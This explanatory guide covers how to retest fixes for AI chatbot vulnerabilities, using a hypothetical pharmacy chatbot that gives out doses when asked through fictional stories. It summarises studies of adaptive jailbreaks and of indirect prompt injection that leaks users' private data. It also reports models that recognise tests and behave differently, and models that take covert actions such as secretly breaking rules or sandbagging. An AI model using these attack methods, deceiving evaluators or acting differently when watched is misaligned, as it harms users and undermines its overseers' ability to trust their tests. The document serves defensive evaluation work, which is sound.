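When testers stop getting past a system's defences, either the fix works or the test was too weak, and no single check can show which. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists retesting after repairs as the last of its eight general steps. It gives that step only one line, but its advice on testing for particular attacks covers much of the method. Guidance from the UK's AISI and its staff covers much of the rest.

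### Recording the configuration

Before repeating any attack, the tester writes down exactly what she is attacking. For the pharmacy's chatbot, she records the version of the rented model, its standing instructions, each filter's settings, the database's contents and the tools the chatbot can use. She also records the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. OWASP wants all of these to match the version that customers use. The Japan AI Safety Institute also has testers note any limits on how many requests a user can send, and whether the company trains the model on users' data.

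Nobody should change the configuration until the test is over. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), likewise calls for evaluations tied to a fixed version of the model. The pharmacy may not be able to guarantee a fixed version, because the AI developer can update the rented model. But it can run the same attacks on the old and repaired configurations on the same day. If the old one still gives out doses 30% of the time and the repaired one doesn't, the fix is the likely reason. If both refuse, something else has changed, and the pharmacy can't yet attribute the refusals to the fix.

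Testers must also judge replies the same way before and after the fix. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a researcher put 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times each, without any special attack. A program that looked for typical refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request. When the researcher read the replies informally, only about 42% of the requests had one. If the pharmacy used such a program before the fix and had a pharmacist read the replies afterwards, the success rate could fall by more than half even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

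A careful record lets somebody else repeat the test and shows which version the results apply to, but it is not evidence that the fix works.

### Replaying the attack

A fix hasn't removed the problem if the recorded attack succeeds even once in a replay test. If the attack fails every time, the tester has to work out how strongly that shows the fix works.

Suppose another attack on the pharmacy's chatbot succeeded half the time before the fix. The tester replays it five times and gets five refusals. If nothing had changed, the chance of five refusals would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so something probably did change. But the attack may still work fairly often.

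To find out how often, she looks for the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with her result. If the remaining rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* replays fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives an upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five replays, the bound is 45%. The five refusals are therefore compatible with a fix that stopped the attack completely or one that lowered its success rate from 50% to 45%.

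Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn researchers not to infer from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is easier to remember:

| Replays, all unsuccessful | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
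|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 95% means that if the tester used this method on many fixes, the true rate would exceed her bound at most 5% of the time. Lowering that to 1% would take 90 clean replays instead of 59 to get the bound under 5%.

If one of the 59 replayed attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the attack's success rate rises to 7.8%. A test planned from the start with 93 replays can include one success and still keep the bound under 5%. But the tester can't discard an unlucky run and start again. If the true rate is 5%, a single run of 59 replays has about a 5% chance of showing no successes. If the developers keep making useless changes and asking for another run, the chance that at least one run in ten shows no successes is about 39%. The tester should therefore report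 every run, including those that the fix failed.

A small remaining success rate can still matter because attackers can also repeat an attack. At a rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. The tester would need 299 clean replays to bring her upper bound on the success rate down to 1%. She would need about 5,800 to bound the attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts at 5%. A program can run that many replays on a chatbot cheaply if it can also judge the replies.

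The tester can't prove that the rate is zero, however many replays she makes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a more general form of the method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives both a lower and an upper bound. When a sample contained no harmful replies, the lower bound was zero. The sample was therefore compatible with a rate of zero, but also with many small positive rates.

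The calculation assumes that the test catches every success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before accepting that it found none. If the pharmacy's grading program catches only 80% of doses, perhaps because it misses those written as "two tablets", 59 apparently clean replays give a bound of about 6.2% instead of 4.95%. A pharmacist could estimate how many doses the program misses by reading a sample of replies from before the fix.

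It also depends on the attempts being independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the others. At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same or nearly the same reply whenever it gets the same message, so 59 replays may provide little more evidence than one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) first tested models conventionally, with three replies per prompt at a temperature of zero. Several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts. But even if the three replies were independent and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for each prompt would still be 63%.

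Ulurmak and Kurban point out that dependence between attempts also changes an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose the pharmacy's remaining 1% comes from customers with an old version of the phone app, on which the attack works every time, starting with the first attempt. Somebody with the new app could try 100 times and fail every time. A tester who replays the attack only on the new app would never discover that it still works on the old one.

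Even with perfect grading and independent attempts, the bound applies only to the exact text the tester replayed, because every attempt in her sample repeated that text. If the text is a story about a ship's doctor, 59 refusals don't show how the chatbot would respond to a story about a nurse.

### Testing variants

OWASP suggests testing variants of the recorded attack by replacing words with synonyms or changing its format, and many tools do this automatically. These changes mostly test whether a filter can detect the same attack in a different form. The pharmacy's tester would also want to change the story, the medicine and the language, because she found that the chatbot gives doses in fictional settings.

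The tester gives the fixers some variants to work from and withholds the rest, as Google does with the prompts for its assurance tests.

Suppose she writes 40 variants of the story request and tries each in ten conversations. Before the fix, the chatbot gives a dose in half of the 400 conversations. She picks 30 variants at random for the developers, who retrain the model on them, and holds out the other 10. Then she repeats the test:

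| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 30 variants shown to the developers | 150 doses in 300 conversations (50%) | 0 in 300 (0%) |
| 10 held-out variants | 50 in 100 (50%) | 42 in 100 (42%) |
| All 40 together | 200 in 400 (50%) | 42 in 400 (10.5%) |

If the developers had seen all 40 variants, they might have reported an attack success rate of zero. Readers would have thought the fix had stopped about four-fifths of attacks if the tester had published only the total. The held-out variants show that the model has learned to refuse 30 particular stories, and that the fix has done little about story requests in general.

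She can check whether she was unlucky in choosing which variants to hold out. Say that 8 of the 10 held-out variants still produce a dose at least once, and none of the other 30 does. If the fix's success didn't depend on which variants the developers saw, all 8 would land in the held-out group in about one of every 1.7 million random splits.

If none of the ten held-out variants had worked, the result would be much better, but up to 26% of similar variants could still work. That upper limit comes from applying the formula to the ten variants, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10). The sample size is ten rather than the hundred conversations because variants differ from one another more than repetitions of the same text do. To get the upper limit below 5%, she would need 59 held-out variants, all unsuccessful.

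"Similar" here means drawn from the same source as the variants she tested. If all 40 variants are stories, a perfect result doesn't show that the fix works on quiz questions or translation exercises. She could test whether it works on a new format by showing the developers only stories and quizzes and holding out every translation exercise. This harder test comes closer to showing whether the fix addresses the cause.

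Held-out variants also become less useful as a test over repeated rounds. If the tester shows the developers the eight that still work, they can train the model on those too, and she has to write new ones for the next round. If she tells them only how many still work, she can reuse the variants for longer, but the developers learn less about what to fix. Even then, they could keep adjusting the model until that number fell.

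*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by AISI staff, describes how a hypothetical developer could test fixes at a larger scale. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer patches newly discovered jailbreaks every day by adding them to the training data. To test the patching, it edits a jailbreak into several versions and gives each to a different red teamer, so that the result doesn't depend on what happens to a single jailbreak. It doesn't otherwise train on red-team prompts, because the safeguards could then become good at stopping the red team but remain weak against everyone else.

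### Letting an attacker adapt to the fix

The tester wrote her variants before seeing the fix, but real attackers can study it and design an adaptive attack against it. If the pharmacy has added a filter that checks each reply for a dose, a tester who knows this will look for ways to get the dose without any single reply appearing to contain one.

OWASP's guide, in its section on inputs that trick a model into making mistakes, has testers continue until they have spent as much effort as the relevant attacker could and would. For the pharmacy, that attacker might be an impatient customer who would try for one evening. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with people who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so they let red teamers spend months searching. Their red teamers also get at least as much information about the safeguards as a real attacker would have, and may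 look for jailbreaks online.

The formula for replays doesn't apply to a skilled attacker, who learns from each failure. Her hundredth attempt may be much better than her first, so a count of failures doesn't give the chance that the next attempt will fail. Clymer and colleagues instead plot the number of harmful requests each red teamer gets the model to fulfil against the time spent. They score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. A fix that raises the time to a first useful answer from ten minutes to forty hours has made a large difference, even if the attacker eventually gets one.

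If the attacker fails, the pharmacy knows that a person with her skills and access couldn't beat the fix in the time she had, but someone with a better idea still might. The result is useful only if the report records who attacked, what they knew about the fix, what access they had and how long they spent.

If she succeeds, the developers may object that no customer would know the filter's design. The pharmacy can test this objection by asking a second tester, with only a customer's access, to attack the same fix. Even if that tester fails, the pharmacy shouldn't rely on the design staying secret.

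### Rerunning old findings

A fix for one problem can bring back another. If the developers retrain the chatbot to handle story requests, it may become more willing to reveal its standing instructions, a problem they had fixed in the spring. Regression tests can catch this. OWASP's draft manual on red teaming tells organisations to turn successful attacks into regression tests that run automatically as developers update the system, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual.

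Test results are usually easy to interpret in conventional software. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, explains that if a function always returns the same output for the same input, it will pass its test every time unless a change has broken it. A chatbot, however, can fail a test it passed earlier even if nothing has changed.

Suppose the pharmacy has accepted a remaining success rate of 1% for an old finding and replays the attack 20 times after each update. Even if nothing has changed, the chatbot will give at least one dose in about 18% of these tests. If one dose reopened the finding, the staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The chatbot would give two or more doses in only about 1.7% of tests, but in about 99% if the attack had returned to its old success rate of 30%. The pharmacy could treat one dose as a reason to run more replays and two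 or more as a reason to reopen the finding.

If the old attacks still fail, the update hasn't restored them to near their former strength. But the developers have long known about these attacks and may have trained the model on them, so passing becomes weaker evidence over time that the model can resist new attacks. The tester can keep the collection useful by adding new variants of each old attack.

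### Measuring harm to legitimate use

OWASP also calls for testing with harmless inputs, to check that the defences don't interfere with ordinary use. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organisation GovAI asks developers to report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts.

The pharmacy could put the same 500 harmless questions to the chatbot before and after the fix. Suppose it refuses 15 of them before and 40 after, an increase from 3% to 8%. Because the questions are the same, the tester can also see which ones changed:

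| | Answered after the fix | Refused after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Answered before the fix | 455 | 30 |
| Refused before the fix | 5 | 10 |

She can judge whether the fix has made refusals more common only from the 35 questions whose outcomes changed. If it hadn't, each would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the chance of at least 30 of the 35 becoming refusals would be about 1 in 90,000. She can therefore be confident that the fix caused the increase, provided nothing else changed.

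She should read the 30 new refusals. If they all concern aspirin labels, the developers may be able to narrow the filter. If they have nothing in common, the fix may have made the model more cautious in general, which is harder to correct.

The measured increase in refusals depends on which harmless questions are tested. Questions that resemble forbidden ones, such as "What does the label on this packet say?", are good for revealing over-refusal but would overstate how often customers will meet it. A random sample of real customers' questions gives a better estimate of the overall effect on customers. If the chatbot receives 10,000 harmless questions a day and refuses an extra 5% of them, 500 more questions a day go unanswered. The pharmacy could test both sets and report the results separately.

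If the repaired chatbot refuses none of 500 randomly chosen questions that it used to answer, the 95% upper bound on its refusal rate for such questions is about 0.6%. At 10,000 such questions a day, it could still refuse up to 60. Even without new refusals, its answers may have become vaguer or less accurate, so a pharmacist should compare some answers from before and after the fix without knowing which are which.

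### Testing the deployed product

A fix can pass every test on a developer's copy and never reach customers, so the last step is to repeat the main tests on the live product, as customers use it. OWASP advises sending attacks through the system's normal entry point, so that the same filters and detection apply as in real use.

The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that results from a test environment may differ from those on the live system. It also notes that red teams may ask to have some monitoring turned off while they work, so that staff don't get too many alerts. The pharmacy has to turn that monitoring back on for the follow-up test. A dose that gets through but alerts the staff is a less serious failure than one that nobody notices, if the staff can respond in time.

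Some faults appear only at this stage. Suppose the pharmacy's fix was to delete dosing tables from the chatbot's database. If the chatbot searches an index built from that database, the index may still contain the old text. OWASP tells testers to confirm that a deleted document is also gone from the index and from any stored search results. The pharmacy may also have updated its website but not its phone app. GovAI recommends assessing safeguards separately for each major form in which a company offers a model, since the safeguards can differ between them.

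Some defences are awkward to test together with the rest. If the pharmacy bans the tester's account after every few attempts, she will spend most of her time opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the account open but telling red teamers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty based on how long a separate team takes to get round a ban. They also allow the test version to differ from the live one if experts judge that the difference doesn't make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

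If the live product passes, the fix is in place and working on the day of the test, in the versions the tester tried. It may stop working after the next update.

### Rules for closing a finding

The pharmacy should decide what counts as passing before it sees any results. Otherwise, developers who need to launch on Monday can see that 4% of attacks still succeed and then set the limit at 5%. In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

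For the dosing problem, the pharmacy's conditions might be:

| Test | Condition for closing the finding |
|---|---|
| Replay | No dose in 300 conversations |
| Held-out variants | No dose from 59 variants, with ten conversations each |
| Adaptive attack | No dose in two days' work by a tester who knows the design of the fix |
| Old findings | None succeeds more often than the rate already accepted |
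| Harmless questions | Refusals of ordinary questions rise by at most one percentage point |
| Live product | The website and the app both pass a shorter version of these tests |

Strict conditions will reject some good fixes. If an attack still works 0.1% of the time after a fix, it has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 replays. The pharmacy could allow one or two successes in a longer test, as long as it decides this in advance. It could also use looser conditions for less serious findings. OWASP cautions against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in testing.

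Clymer and colleagues set their threshold on the harm expected from misuse of the model, not on the success rate of any one attack. Their developer releases the model only if the estimated harm is below the threshold, and keeps testing after release. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They call the month arbitrary. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a month was short enough. It would be too long if someone could use a jailbreak to cause large-scale harm within days.

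Each finding also needs a named owner with the authority to close it. The owner signs a record of the conditions, all the test results, the exact configuration and any remaining risk the pharmacy has accepted. If the tests fail, the owner decides whether to try another fix, restrict the chatbot or take it offline.

Finally, the record lists what will reopen the finding. Any change to the model, the standing instructions, the filters, the database or the chatbot's tools should trigger a retest, as should offering the chatbot in a new language. OWASP recommends rerunning tests regularly and at least before each deployment. The chatbot can also become easier to attack even if the pharmacy changes nothing. The AI Security Institute lists new ways of getting around safeguards among the outside developments that can affect what users get a model to do. The owner therefore needs to follow newly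 published jailbreaks and set a date for the next test in case nothing else triggers one.

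## How well fixes have held up when attacked again

A fix that has passed its tests can still fail later. Conventional software has the longest record of such failures, so it is a useful baseline for AI.

### Patched software flaws that came back

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero team, examined the 18 zero-days made public between January and mid-June that year and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched.

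The earlier patches had failed in several ways. In Windows and the Chromium browser, developers had blocked the path used by a demonstration attack without correcting the underlying mistake, so attackers reached it by another path. A patch for the iPhone's operating system checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. In other cases, developers undid a good patch. They fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, in 2013 and removed the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. A regression test could have caught the removal, while variant tests are designed to catch patches that block only one path.

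Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) extends the count to the whole of 2022. Variants made up 17 of that year's 41 zero-days, or 41%, up from 25% in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited as zero-days in 2020 or 2021. Google thinks less thorough patches and better recognition of variants may both have contributed to the rise.

The share may be different now, because attackers have changed their targets. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for 15 of the 41 zero-days in 2022. By 2025 their share had fallen below 10%, and almost half of the zero-days were in business software and equipment.

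These counts show that attackers exploit incomplete fixes and that thorough repairs would have prevented many of these zero-days. They don't measure how often patches fail. If developers patched 10,000 flaws and attackers got around 17 of the patches, only 0.17% of patches would have failed, but those 17 could still make up 41% of a year's zero-days.

As a remedy, Project Zero's Stone encourages developers to share their plan for a fix early with the person who found the flaw, who can then check whether it deals with the underlying mistake. Google adds that researchers often report a flaw without looking at how the patch works. This supports giving red teams at least a chance to comment on a fix before release, though neither count compares patches the finder had reviewed with patches the finder hadn't.

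### Twelve published defences for AI

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had stopped almost all attacks in the tests their designers reported. But researchers usually test such defences with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence.

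Nasr and colleagues, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat each defence. Their programs ran an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% against each |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
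| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against the other |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% against one; the other failed every time |

Only 2% of the attacks in a benchmark's fixed set worked on one of the trained models, but 96% of the new attacks did. The 2% figure was accurate, but it covered only the benchmark's attacks, much as the pharmacy's perfect score covered only the 30 stories its developers had already seen.

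The experiment also shows that secrecy gives little protection. The attack program succeeded against one of the hidden checks 76% of the time without information about how the check worked, and 95% of the time with its full design.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest, and together they beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with a search program on a subset of cases. The contestants succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, because only one of them had to succeed for a case to count. Even so, a company that tests a fix only with a program could miss attacks that a human would find.

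A repaired commercial product may fail less than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, to test whether a defence could be beaten rather than how much computing that would take. They also attacked most of the defences one at a time, whereas a commercial product may combine several and ban users who keep attacking it. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem in their tests, though they still recommend filters for stopping less skilled attackers. The experiment is still evidence against declaring a fix successful just because known attacks no longer work.

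Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers who design a defence to spend time attacking it themselves, since they are "often in the best position to find its weaknesses". This is consistent with the case against self-review, because readers can believe a designer who reports breaking her own fix, but one who fails to break it may not have tried hard enough.

### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested its own fix for Gemini against both old and new attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied prompt injection against a model that reads a user's email or calendar. An attack succeeded if the planted instructions got the model to send the attacker private information, such as a passport number.

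Against Gemini 2.0, which had no defence of this kind, an attacker could build a highly successful attack for less than $10. For Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that ignored the planted instructions, and trained the model on them. They included the email tool in the training but held out the calendar tool. Then three attack programs designed new attacks against the retrained model:

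| Tool and attack program | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker would use the best program available, and TAP still succeeded more than half the time on email and almost every time on the calendar. Its best calendar attack took 2,160 queries to build, half as many as against the old model. The training nearly eliminated attacks that use random-looking text (Beam Search) but was much less effective against attacks in ordinary language.

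Before running these programs, Shi and colleagues had tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools held out of the training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The researchers write that they would have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had stopped there. The 18% and the 94.6% come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much adapting helps an attacker. But the results do show that a fix can do well on held-out material and still fail against an attack designed for the repaired system.

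Besides having had this training, Gemini 2.5 is more capable than the other model, and Shi and colleagues think this made it harder to protect against attacks in ordinary language. They had found that models good at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, because they follow malicious instructions well too. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests. The researchers tested the model without the filters and other protections that Google's products add.

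New attacks don't always beat old ones. In an earlier experiment, the researchers added eight different defences to Gemini 2.0 and attacked each with the three programs. Attacks designed against the defended model did at least as well as those designed against the undefended model in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give an attack program confusing feedback, which misdirects its search even though the model is still vulnerable. Testers who discard their old attacks once they have an adaptive one could therefore miss a weakness that rerunning the old ones would reveal.

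Google DeepMind built and tested this fix itself, and still published the 94.6% figure. Reviewers evidently aren't always lenient with their own work, at least when they have committed to trying new attacks.

### How far a fix carries over from a few examples

An older study, *Rapid Response* (2024), gives more reason for optimism about fixing jailbreaks one by one. It proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly. A program generates many similar jailbreaks from a few observed examples, and the developers train a safeguard on all of them. In the researchers' benchmark, both jailbreaks like the examples and unfamiliar ones succeeded substantially less often, while the model refused only modestly more harmless requests.

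A fix can therefore cover more than the attacks that prompted it. Generating the extra examples was important to this result, which suggests that the pharmacy's developers should ask for variants of an attack even if the tester has reported only one. But a fix that succeeds on a benchmark of jailbreaks may still fail against an attacker who studies the new safeguard to find a way around it.

Rapid response could still work if the developers also fix the attacker's next jailbreak quickly. Suppose an attacker takes seven days to find a new jailbreak each time the old one stops working. The attacker then has a working jailbreak one-eighth of the time if the developers notice and fix each one in a day, and three-quarters of the time if they take three weeks. The researchers say real-time detection needs more work, and without it the developers might take much longer than three weeks.

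### Whether repeated fixing makes attacks more expensive

The rapid-response calculation depends on how long it takes to find a new attack, and there is some evidence that this time has grown. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

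That is a difference of about 40 times, but it comes from one search on each of two systems, so some of it may be luck. If two systems were equally hard to break and successful ideas turned up at random at a constant average rate, one search would take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. The institute had also tested many other systems and could choose which two to compare.

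The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and progress has been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute says that some safeguards cover only one kind of misuse, so a developer that cites evidence that biological attacks have become harder has shown little about cyberattacks.

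Models don't seem to become safer just by becoming more capable. Using attacks from a public contest, the institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. It attributes the gains mainly to effort, including extra layers of defence and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. This fits the view that fixing the problems red teams find helps, though it doesn't separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of the added layers.

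Anthropic's jailbreak defenses have gone through a longer series of attacks and repairs. Its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants in a bug bounty then found one universal jailbreak, and further testing exposed the two weaknesses that led to the redesign. The company's red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

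The number of hours spent testing is more informative than the number of attempts. The testers averaged almost two attempts a minute, so many of the 198,000 attempts were probably small changes to the same idea rather than independent tests. Anthropic also ran the test itself, and government testers might have found more in the same time.

The redesign also reduced the side effects of the first version, which had raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. During a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to computing costs. This is good evidence that repeated attacks and repairs can make a system harder to break without making it less useful, but it doesn't show that the system is unbreakable.

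### What FAR.AI's prices measure

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI made its July 2026 estimates of the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. The team divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and combined these into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red teamer chose the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks.

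| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation. If the developers of Grok and Gemini had patched those prompts, the patches gave little protection against new versions of the same techniques.

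None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, but by the formula for unsuccessful replays, up to 0.3% of all such attacks could still work. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make this less likely but don't rule it out.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It found no universal jailbreak for the slightly older GPT-5.5 either, but the UK institute's testers developed one for cyberattacks. OpenAI may have patched that jailbreak before FAR.AI's test. If it hadn't, GPT-5.5 is another system that withstood a large set of fixed attacks but failed against people who could adapt their attacks.

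The leaderboard's closest thing to a before-and-after test of a fix is its comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains (chemistry, explosives, nuclear and radiological weapons, and cyberattacks), Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. If the developer improved its safeguards for biology, the improvement didn't carry over to those domains.

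Even the improvement in biology is uncertain. A program graded the replies, and it missed about a third of the successful biology attacks in a sample that people checked. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67% and not count as universal. The ten universal attacks recorded on Grok 4.3 show that the program missed a smaller share for some attacks. But the sample didn't include Grok 4.5, whose replies may have been harder for the program to grade. Timm and colleagues consider the errors too similar across models to change the overall ranking, which is plausible when the counts are as far apart as 385 and zero.

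They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of building and improving layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies also have the best-documented cooperation with government testers. That cooperation could help explain their results, but so could higher spending on safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing before and after a fix can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the pharmacy's developers retrain the chatbot on the tester's conversations, which are all neatly typed, come from accounts that have never bought anything and make their request in the first message. The chatbot might learn to refuse doses in conversations that look like these, but keep giving them to customers who ramble and misspell. New variants from the same tester wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would look like tests too. A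 filter that checks every reply for a dose is less prone to this problem, because it doesn't need to consider who is asking.

The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that deliberately performed badly. No model wrote in its reasoning that it meant to do so, but in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and acted differently. The search could find only what models wrote down.

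In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to reason about written principles against such behaviour, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

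But the models often wrote that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this belief itself reduced covert actions. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the fall came from models recognising the tests. The training clearly changed how the models behaved in the evaluations, but the rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

The collaborators looked for an explanation that would make their own success less impressive, and published what they found. They did so even though Apollo had helped study the fix as well as measure its effect, which might seem a reason to distrust the result. A separate evaluator that only counted covert actions before and after the training would have reported the same large fall but missed this reason for caution.

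Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary use. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took records of its staff's coding work with AI agents, stopped each one partway and had the new model continue. A simulator replaced outside tools so that the model couldn't do real damage. When OpenAI asked another model to tell the original records from the simulated ones, it chose correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5 might still notice clues that the other model missed.

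The method showed that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than its predecessor, though almost always in minor ways, such as ignoring a user's limits on what it could change in the code. The pharmacy could test its repaired chatbot similarly. It could take real customers' conversations, remove personal details and add a disguised request for a dose at the end, then compare the replies with those in the tester's conversations. If the chatbot gave doses much more often in the customers' conversations, the fix would have worked mainly in the tester's.

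## Who should run the follow-up test, and what existing rules require

A poor fix can look good because the test was weak or because the tester wanted it to pass. The pharmacy could assign the follow-up test to the developers who made the fix, the tester who found the flaw, another team inside the company, or an outside body such as a testing firm or a government institute.

### Four possible testers

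| | Knowledge of the attack | Independence | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who made the fix | Medium: mostly what the report told them | Low | Full | Hours |
| Original finder | High | High if she only reported, low if she helped design the fix | Good for an employee, often only the public product for an outsider | Days |
| Fresh internal team | Low at first | Medium: no stake in the fix, but the same employer | Nearly full | Days to weeks |
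| Outside body | Low at first, unless it found the flaw | High, if the developer doesn't control its pay or its conclusions | Whatever the developer grants | Weeks to months |

Independence matters more for adaptive attacks than for replay tests. If the pharmacy has decided in advance that a replay test means 300 conversations and that any dose is a failure, the developers have little room to favour their own fix. They can run the replays themselves, as long as somebody else can check the logs and the grading. In an adaptive attack, the tester decides nearly everything, including what to try and when to stop. A developer who gives up after an afternoon can report the same result, "no dose", as one who has tried everything.

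The original finder is the best person to check a replay, because she knows which details of her attack mattered. If it worked only when she built up the story over several messages, a developer who pasted the whole story into one message would get refusals and wrongly credit the fix. She is also well placed to write variants, because she remembers the quiz and the translation exercise she left out of her report. But she will probably return to the kinds of attack that worked before, so someone new may do better at the adaptive attack.

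If she helped design the fix, she has a stake in its success. The pharmacy can still use some of her knowledge by having her write the variants before she discusses any fix and give them to a colleague to run later. That way, her hopes for the filter can't influence which variants she writes.

A finder can also have a stake in the fix failing. A bounty hunter who earns money for each way around a fix will try hard to find one and may exaggerate what she finds. This bias does less damage than a bias toward passing the fix, because a developer can check a reported attack by replaying it, while the attacks a lenient tester never tried leave nothing to replay.

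OpenAI had four returning private red-teaming organisations test GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company prefers groups that have worked with it over many launches because they already know its rules and systems and improve their techniques over time. Like any hired testers, they may be more lenient because they hope for another contract.

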